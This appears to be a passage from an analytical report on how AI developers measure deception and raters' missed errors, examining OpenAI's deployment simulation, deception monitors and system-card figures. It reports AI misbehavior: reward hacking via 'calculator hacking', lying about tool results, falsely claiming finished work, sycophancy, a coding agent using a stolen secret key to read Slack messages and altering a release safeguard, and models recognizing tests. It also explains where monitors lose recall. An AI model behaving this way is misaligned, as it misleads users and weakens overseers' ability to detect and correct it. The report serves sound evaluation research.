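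Even on these easier questions, the largest developers disclose little. The three indicators belong to a group of 12 about where training data comes from. IBM met all 12, so a company can evidently meet them and stay in business. Google and Meta each met four, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research center that helps run the index, gives OpenAI's o3 model no points on any of the three indicators about workers.

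The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although more than half of the indicators were new and the organizers had made some others stricter. It also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (May 2026) described a separate review of whether model providers share information such as usage data, incident reports and user feedback. The review found that several leading organizations were working out what to share, while the rest were slow to start.

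Agreement between scorers can reveal little about whether their verdicts are right, as the index's own scoring shows. Two people scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 verdicts, which works out to a kappa of very roughly 0.75. The companies then saw their scores and could clarify, correct or update what they had disclosed, and the average score rose by 9.7 points out of 100. Most of this rise was presumably due to incomplete information rather than careless scoring. Both scorers had read the same information, so they agreed on verdicts that later had to change.

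### Pass rates on hidden test items

Test items with known answers measure a rater's accuracy directly. If a developer hides wrong answers among a rater's ordinary work, the share the rater approves is the false approval rate for those items. The developer also has to include right answers to measure how often the rater rejects them.

The test items must be as hard to judge as real errors. Hosking and colleagues' attention check was too easy to reveal anything about factual mistakes. Better items would come from errors that experts recently found in the model's own outputs, including those that raters caught. A test of only the errors that raters had missed would make the raters look worse than they are.

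A higher pass rate could mean raters have become more careful or better trained. It could also mean that they have learned to recognize the items, or that the developer has dropped the ones raters kept failing. Old items also stop being representative, because a new model makes different mistakes. Readers could judge a rise much better if the developer also published how many items were new and how often first-time raters passed them.

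Breaking the results down by rating time and task difficulty helps explain why raters miss errors. Suppose raters catch 80% of the errors in easy tasks when given three minutes and 95% when given twenty, but only 30% and 35% of the errors in hard tasks. More time would then prevent most of the misses on easy tasks but few of those on hard tasks, where raters lack knowledge or tools. The pattern for hard tasks seems realistic, since OpenAI's experienced contractors missed many planted bugs even with about 50 minutes per answer.

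### Approvals that experts overturn

A developer can also send a random sample of approved answers to experts and publish the share they overturn. OpenAI ran a similar check with ordinary contractors instead of experts, and the second contractors gave poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

A rise in the share of approvals that experts overturn means that raters are approving more bad answers, but not necessarily that the raters have got worse. Suppose experts consistently overturn 5% of approvals on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a fifth of the work to half, the overall figure rises from 8% to 12.5% even though the raters are no worse at either kind of task. Separate figures for easy and hard tasks would show that only the mix of tasks had changed.

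A developer that wanted a low figure could choose lenient reviewers, tell them that someone had already approved the answer, or give them very little time. Even a figure measured in good faith doesn't give the false approval rate unless experts also review some of the rejected answers.

### Disagreement between experts and raters during training

The most revealing of these statistics would compare experts' judgments with raters' at several points in one training run. The developer would save a copy of the model at each point, have every copy answer the same requests, and ask both experts and raters to judge the answers.

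A single disagreement figure could hide the change that matters. Take 1,000 answers from an early copy and 1,000 from a late one:

| | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 80 | 70 |
| Right answers that raters rejected | 60 | 30 |
| Total disagreement with experts | 14% | 10% |
| False approval rate | 40% | 70% |

The raters seem to agree with the experts more often, while the remaining errors are getting much harder for raters to catch. A rise in total disagreement would also be ambiguous, because raters might be approving more wrong answers or rejecting more right ones. The developer should therefore report the two kinds of disagreement separately.

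A fair test for rater exploitation would count only the requests that both copies of the model got wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A developer could still make the trend look better by choosing which copies to report, so it should set the reporting schedule before training starts.

At the rates used earlier for an audit, expert grades for 2,000 chat answers from each of five copies would cost about $344,000. Scoring the same answers with the reward model, which stands in for the raters, would add little to the cost. If the average score rose during training for answers that experts judged wrong but stayed level for right ones, training would be producing wrong answers that earn more reward, and the developer would know which answers to show the raters first.

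## Comparing successive models on the same conversations

Unlike saved copies from a single training run, successive releases differ in much more than how much training they have had, and people use them under different conditions. If evaluators approve more of a new model's errors than they did of the old model's, the new model may be more misleading, but the increase could also come from changes in the users, their requests, the software around the model or the evaluators themselves.

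A developer can remove most of these differences by having both models respond to the same conversations and having the same people judge the replies. OpenAI already does part of this by replaying old conversations with a new model before its release and counting several kinds of misbehavior in the replies. It doesn't measure whether a person would have believed the replies.

### What changes besides the model

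People write different prompts when they use a better model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, with at least ten attempts each. The DALL-E 3 group came closer to the target. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when using DALL-E 3. A comparison of a chatbot's ordinary traffic before and after a release would mix the effect of the new model with the effect of changed prompts.

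The software around a model can also affect results. A third group in the same experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, and 58% of the improvement disappeared. Chatbots have a similar hidden component, the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Developers can change it overnight without changing the model.

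Evaluators change as well. Voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher over time, even towards models that had not changed. Automated graders change whenever a developer rewrites their instructions or replaces the model behind them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing its safety scores with those in older cards, because the company's policies, graders and test sets have changed.

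The choice of test conversations can also favor the new model. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations where users had reported an error by an earlier model. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of requests wrong, and half of each model's errors are on requests the other also gets wrong. On a test made up of the old model's errors, the old model is wrong every time and the new one half the time, although they are equally accurate. A test made up of the new model's errors would favor the old model, and a random sample of requests would favor neither.

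Finally, the result depends on whether the tester counts errors by claim or by reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5's individual claims in those user-reported conversations were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply.

### The leftover-errors effect

A model's false approval rate can rise without the model becoming more persuasive if its obvious mistakes are fixed first, as with the imaginary model described earlier. For example, suppose raters miss 20% of easy errors and 70% of hard ones, and a new model avoids most of the old model's easy errors but none of its hard ones.

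| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 50 | 10 |
| Hard errors | 50 | 50 |
| Easy errors that raters approved | 10 | 2 |
| Hard errors that raters approved | 35 | 35 |
| All errors that raters approved | 45 of 100 | 37 of 60 |
| False approval rate | 45% | 62% |

The false approval rate has risen by 17 points, but users are better off because raters approve 37 wrong answers instead of 45.

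If h is the share of errors that are hard, the false approval rate in this example is

0.7h + 0.2(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.5h.

The new model raises h from 50% to 83%. Since h can't exceed 100%, leftover errors alone could never push the rate above 70%. A rate of 80% would show that raters had started to miss more errors of the same kind. Real errors don't divide cleanly into two kinds, though, so an auditor will seldom know the maximum rate that leftover errors alone could produce.

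Experiments with automated graders suggest that the effect can be large. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and then checked one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

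The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, and the checker could notice the contradictions. The stronger ones more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern in difficult mathematics with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three detected errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

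People seem to have trouble with some of the same errors as these models, though they may not react to errors in exactly the same way. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both human readers and language models found contradictions and invented facts easier to detect than omissions, which a reader can notice only by thinking of something that isn't on the page.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, how easily a checker caught an error depended much more on which model had made it than on how difficult the question was. Wrong answers to hard problems were not consistently harder to catch than wrong answers to easy ones, so sorting errors by question difficulty would not have shown which were likely to be missed.

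### Comparisons that allow for leftover errors

The simplest remedy is to report how many wrong answers raters approve per 1,000 requests, alongside the false approval rate. The count matters most to users, and in the example it falls. But it can't show whether the remaining errors have become more convincing.

An auditor can check this by counting only the requests that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did in their experiment. If the old model also made all 60 of the new model's errors in the example, raters approve 37 of the 60 from each model. The false approval rate is then 62% for both, and the apparent rise disappears. If raters had instead approved 48 of the new model's 60, the rate would have risen from 62% to 80%, and fixing easy errors could not have caused the increase.

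This comparison has two weaknesses. First, it ignores requests that only the new model gets wrong, so it could miss an entirely new kind of error. The auditor should therefore report those errors separately. Second, two models can give different wrong answers to the same request. When Zhou and colleagues compared models only on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, the stronger models' errors were still much harder to catch, even though the experiment hadn't trained those models to win the checkers' approval. So a rise on shared requests isn't proof of rater exploitation, though it is much better evidence than an overall rise.

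Besides severity, experts can record what kind of error each answer contains, such as an omission or an invented fact. The auditor then calculates each model's false approval rate for each kind of error and weights both models' rates by the same mix of kinds. With an equal mix of easy and hard errors, the new model in the example scores 45%, the same as the old one. The experts should assign the labels without knowing the raters' verdicts, since they might otherwise call an error hard only because raters missed it.

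### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explained how OpenAI tests a new model on old conversations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each message, and delete what came after.
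2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had been tracking.
4. Add any such kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and calculate how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

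The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All used the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to much of the work people do with ChatGPT.

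Eleven of the list's 20 categories concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine included several ways of misleading a user: lying about what a tool had returned, falsely claiming to have finished a task, presenting uncertain information as certain, and stating something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicated that it was false.

GPT-5 Thinking assigned all the labels, which could be a problem because it was judging its own successors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether language models are more lenient toward their own errors. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which model had written each one. The analysis allowed for the fact that some models are more lenient than others and that some models' errors are easier to accept.

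All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepts 40% of other models' errors would accept between 61% and 85% of its own. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 are different models, so the effect on OpenAI's figures may be smaller. But if each release resembles the grader less than the last, the grader could become stricter from one release to the next without anyone changing its instructions.

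The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it compared the forecasts with, and both corrections made its method look worse. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

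### How accurate the forecasts were

For harmful content, the team compared its method, deployment simulation, with a test OpenAI already used, which consisted of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the frequency of a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the older test in 7 (54%).

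That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Only 4 of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the test's prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. None of the 13 changes involved deceiving users, because the older test doesn't cover that. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

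Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. But any method that knew which kinds of misbehavior were common would get a high correlation, because some kinds are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

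Williams and colleagues formally compared their forecasts with that simple assumption, and the forecasts did no better overall. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where rates had changed less. The method is thus most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, and developers most need a warning in those cases.

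A few categories show how uneven the results were. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating known falsehoods as fact | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which anyone relying on the old rate would have missed. It also predicted that known falsehoods would become half as common, but they became more common.

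Across all the releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be either 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The company doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Calculator hacking

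The largest miss was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then acts as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage. The arithmetic may well be right, but a user who thinks the model looked something up trusts the answer more than they should.

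The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later used that model to replay older conversations, its automated audit found the habit, so the method could have given a warning before the release. This result is encouraging, but the habit was fairly common and was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in this ChatGPT traffic, so there is little evidence about how likely the method is to find a rare problem.

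For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it had become three times as common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

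forecast / actual = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ].

The left bracket measures the effect of using old conversations, and the right bracket the effect of an unrealistic simulation. They can partly cancel out if one is above 1 and the other below.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, a mismatch it has since fixed.

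Reusing old conversations caused fewer problems than the DALL-E experiment might suggest, but the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was probably smaller for users than the change from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3. Williams and colleagues warn that their result may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

OpenAI has since improved the comparison for coding agents by replaying each task with both the old model and the new one. If the simulation distorts both models' behavior equally, the distortion cancels out when the two are compared, but the effect won't always be equal. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms about invented facts, and that this may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

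Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests to other systems, and an untested model shouldn't do that to real files and systems. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. The simulations are much more realistic when this second model can consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses. A judge, also a language model, was asked which of two sessions was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

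The team also found that misbehavior rates drift while a model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments, although the largest changes tended to come between deployments. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during this time, so the drift can't all be attributed to users. Someone who compared one week before a release with one week after could easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model.

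### Whether the model recognized the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When the team asked another copy of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test or real use, it answered "test" for 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

GPT-5.2 also rarely reasoned explicitly in its chain of thought about being tested for alignment. It did so in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in tests designed to measure alignment. A reply under a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests a possible reason the rate was lower in replays than in real use. Models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that may happen less often in a simulation without tools.

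This advantage may not last. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. If a model checks its work more carefully when it suspects a test, replays will understate how often it is wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

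The sycophantic version of GPT-4o shows how a release can pass its tests when they mostly measure approval. OpenAI writes that the results of its standard tests, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good, as did those of the small user trial. The company judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product.

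The expert testers, some of whom had doubts, are experienced model designers who talk with each new model before launch and judge whether it behaves as it should. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress, and they could not directly stop a launch.

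OpenAI went ahead with the release because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

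The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured success partly by the same kind of click that the update's training had rewarded. A model that had learned to get clicks by agreeing with people would do well in the trial.

A comparison with expert grades might have caught it. Suppose OpenAI had taken 1,000 old conversations in which someone described a risky plan or a doubtful belief, and had both versions reply. In this invented example, raters approve 700 of the old version's replies and 800 of the new version's. Experts judge that 100 of the old version's approved replies are bad advice, as are 260 of the new version's. The new version's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher, but the number of replies that are both approved and sound falls from 600 to 540.

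Expert grades would have missed some problems. Praise for a mediocre poem isn't wrong in any way that an expert can check, and some of the harm may have built up over many messages. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of past chats can sometimes make sycophancy worse, which a test of single replies could miss. A small random sample also might not have contained enough conversations of the right kind for the experts to grade.

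After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. The 20 categories in deployment simulation include encouraging delusions and emotional dependence, but not ordinary flattery.

### Adding raters and experts to the replays

Deployment simulation counts misbehavior whether or not anyone would have noticed it, and it leaves out most honest mistakes. A false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false, so an honest but convincing error about tax law would probably not appear in any category. To measure how often a model misleads its evaluators, OpenAI would also need an expert to grade whether each reply is right and an ordinary rater to decide whether to approve it.

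Most of what this comparison needs already exists. OpenAI would draw a random sample of conversations whose latest request has a checkable answer, and have the old and new models each write a reply. Experts and raters would then judge the replies as in a re-grading audit. The raters would judge both models' replies in random order over the same few weeks, so that any change in their standards would affect both models equally.

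OpenAI would also have to decide which system prompt to use. Giving both models the same prompt isolates the effect of the model, while giving each its own shows what users will experience. Either choice is reasonable, but if the prompt changes along with the model, OpenAI can't tell from the comparison which of them made the difference.

Measuring ordinary errors would take far fewer replies than OpenAI uses now, because they are much more common than the misbehavior it tracks. OpenAI replays hundreds of thousands of conversations because most of that misbehavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. As in the earlier estimate for comparing two versions of a model, 7,700 conversations and roughly $600,000 would be enough if both models get the same 5% of requests wrong. Estimating the total number of the old model's errors that got past raters would cost more, because that budget has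 experts check the old model only where the new one failed.

People would have to read the conversations, whereas OpenAI's published method leaves the labeling to an automated grader. The company would need stronger privacy protections or could ask some users for permission. It could also use public conversations, though these gave OpenAI less accurate forecasts.

The results could be checked the same way as OpenAI's existing forecasts. The company would record the expected false approval rate before the release and have experts and raters judge a sample of the new model's real replies afterwards. If the two rates differed widely, the simulation would need more work before anyone relied on it.

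Replaying conversations would still leave one gap, because no user receives the replayed answers and a rater has to stand in for the person who asked. A real user might ask a follow-up question, or try the advice and discover that it doesn't work. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were predicting how often a model misbehaves. Single replies can't be used to measure how often people find the mistake later in the conversation.

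## Developers' published deception figures and the graders behind them

Since August 2025, OpenAI has published estimates of how often its models deceive users in ChatGPT. They appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. The estimates fall from 4.8% of replies to 1.6%, but they are not directly comparable because OpenAI kept changing what it measured. Its main results for GPT-6 Astra come from coding tasks.

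| Published | What the grader read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Representative ChatGPT conversations | o3 4.8%, GPT-5 Thinking 2.1% |
| December 2025 | Pre-release tests on ChatGPT users | GPT-5.1 Thinking 7.7%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 1.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking's conversations, replayed with GPT-5.4 Thinking | A chart of rates by category |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking's conversations, replayed with GPT-5.5 | A chart, with some rates higher and some lower |
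| September 2026 | OpenAI employees' coding tasks, replayed with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Rates for 11 kinds of misbehavior combined |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception narrowly, as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. An automated grader, which OpenAI calls a monitor, therefore checks for a mismatch between the answer and the model's chain of thought. This check doesn't require establishing whether the answer is correct or whether the user believed it.

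### The first figures

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran its monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. From tests on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% (the share of its flags that were correct) and its recall at 84% (the share of deceptive conversations it flagged).

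OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking to deceive less by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as answering a question with a broken search tool or describing an image that wasn't there, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning can also increase deception, because a model that cheats or tricks a fallible grader may earn a high reward. The 2.1% figure doesn't measure how much of the remaining deception came from such rewards.

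Some of the flagged replies were fairly harmless. In one category, GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 because it omitted citations that its system prompt required. In many cases it had no relevant sources to cite, so the user was probably not misled.

The figures also leave out much of what ChatGPT wrote. At launch, GPT-5 combined two main models, and the faster one, which had no long chain of thought, answered most questions. The 2.1% rate covers only the slower model, which handled the harder questions. OpenAI notes that models without a long chain of thought may also deceive users, but that this is much harder to study without reasoning to read.

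### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

A simple correction removes the false alarms and adds the missed cases:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

This changes o3's rate from 4.8% to 4.6% and GPT-5 Thinking's from 2.1% to 2.0%. The two kinds of mistake almost cancel out.

However, the correction works only if the monitor is as precise on real traffic as it was on the test set, and precision depends on how common deception is. For example, a monitor might flag 84% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. If half of all replies are deceptive, 99% of its flags are correct, but if only 2% are deceptive, 63% of its flags are correct.

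OpenAI doesn't report what share of its test conversations were deceptive. If that share is s, the published precision and recall imply that the monitor flagged this fraction of the honest conversations:

false alarm rate = 0.84 × (0.19 / 0.81) × s / (1 − s)

If the monitor makes mistakes at the same rates on real traffic, the earlier correction for imperfect expert grades can be applied to its results, with recall as the sensitivity and 1 minus the false alarm rate as the specificity. This correction gives the estimates below.

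| Deceptive share of the test set | False alarm rate | o3, corrected | GPT-5 Thinking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 Thinking does better than o3 in every row, but the improvement could be less than threefold or nearly twentyfold. A test set that was more than about 10% deceptive would imply that false alarms alone exceed 2.1% of replies. If OpenAI's set was above that share, the monitor must raise false alarms less often on ordinary conversations than on the honest ones in the test, perhaps because OpenAI picked difficult examples.

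OpenAI could estimate the monitor's precision by having people check a random sample of flagged replies from each model. About 660 replies would be enough to get within 3 percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure on real traffic. If 2% of replies are deceptive and the monitor catches 84% of them, only about 0.3% of the unflagged replies are deceptive, and someone would have to read around 30,000 unflagged replies to find 100 missed cases.

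A special test set avoids that work, but it can include only deception that someone has already recognized. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, for example, gave a severe rating in 97.6% of repeated readings of 21 real transcripts that staff had labeled severe. To test how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar misbehavior, OpenAI then removed the relevant category from its instructions. Fewer than half of the severe cases were still rated severe, although 95% were rated either severe or one level below. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated severe, so they could easily have missed the rest.

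### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the next deception figures, 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. They came from pre-release A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users. OpenAI did not report precision or recall with them.

The fall from 7.7% to 1.6% is probably real, since both numbers come from the same card and the gap is large. Much of it may be due to a reduction in calculator hacking, in which a model passes off arithmetic as a web search. An online commenter, Jayjader, quotes a passage, apparently by OpenAI, that attributes most of GPT-5.1's deception to this behavior and says a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. If the 7.7% includes calculator hacking, eliminating it would account for at least 3.8 points of the 6.1-point fall.

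The comparison between GPT-5 Thinking's 2.1% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 1.6% is much weaker. The samples were different, and the monitor may have been too. In April 2026, OpenAI added a note to the web version of the card that GPT-5.2 Thinking's chain of thought was somewhat less useful to monitors than GPT-5 Thinking's. If the monitor's recall had dropped from 84% to 64%, the flagged rate would have fallen from 2.1% to 1.6% with no change in deception (ignoring false alarms). There is no evidence that recall fell that far, but a half-point difference is too small to rule it out.

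In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI switched from live traffic to replayed conversations, and from a single total to a chart of categories. It also added two categories, calculator hacking and asking for unnecessary confirmation. Asking for unnecessary confirmation is annoying but seldom misleading, and counting it would raise the total even if the model behaved as before. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for sharp deteriorations, and it doesn't need a consistent total to do that.

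Williams and colleagues later published actual rates for the same models, which partly fill the gap. The four categories in the earlier table (lying about tools, claiming unfinished work was complete, stating known falsehoods and calculator hacking) add up to 0.60% of replies for GPT-5.2 and 0.82% for GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast 0.61% for GPT-5.4, almost no change, but the total rose by about a third. These sums leave out other categories and may count some replies twice, so they can't be compared with the 1.6%.

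OpenAI reports that some deception rates were higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. It warns that the estimates probably have a meaningful bias, because replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself gave different rates from the originals. The apparent increase in fabricated facts may be a side effect of removing personal details. Without a total or a correction for the bias, these results don't show whether GPT-5.5 deceived users more often than GPT-5.2.

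### GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' tasks in Codex with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated the last turn of each replay from 0 to 4 for severity. OpenAI reports 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). This is a drop of 53%, though allowing for chance, the true drop is probably between 30% and 69%. Flags at level 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

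GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, improved less. On 50,319 tasks, it received 42 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It received flags at level 1 or 2 on 14.80% of tasks, compared with 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These rates combine 11 kinds of misbehavior, many of which have little to do with deception. In one level 3 case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that would have blocked a software release. The lower levels are more relevant to deception, because OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical low-severity cases. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that fell, while flags for searching for credentials rose.

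The coding results don't form a consistent series either. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI put the level 3 rate at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.135%, more than ten times as high. Severe misbehavior may have become that much more common, but the two tests used different tasks, and OpenAI has since expanded its list of categories from 6 to 11. Running the newer monitor on GPT-5.5's transcripts would show how much of the increase came from the change in measurement.

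OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become less informative to monitors, so a lower flagged rate could mean either less misbehavior or misbehavior that is harder to detect. If the monitor were less than half as likely to catch Astra's severe misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol's, that alone could produce the drop from 73 flags to 34. A 30% loss of recall would be enough to produce the drop at the lower levels. The severe cases are probably less affected, because actions such as taking a key or changing a safeguard are visible even when the reasoning is uninformative. A false claim to be confident is much harder to identify without informative reasoning.

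Astra also showed more signs of recognizing the test. To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is reassuring, although the check relies on the chain of thought, which has become less informative.

OpenAI says these results are more useful for judging risks inside the company than for directly measuring safety for the public. The card's alignment section and its appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots (agents built on Astra) don't give a deception rate for representative ChatGPT traffic. Comparing OpenAI's figures with another developer's would be even harder, because the two companies could differ in their definitions, monitors and users all at once.

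### Tests designed to draw out dishonesty

System cards also report much higher deception rates from tests in which honesty is difficult. These rates can move in the opposite direction from the rate in ordinary use, as they did in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2.

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
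| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

Some of the failures are less sinister than the rates make them look. A model told to "Only output an integer" can't mention that the image is missing without breaking the instruction. In some of the coding tasks, the instructions didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to write the whole missing program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign. But the failure rate on missing-image prompts also rose when the format was flexible, so strict instructions can't be the whole explanation.

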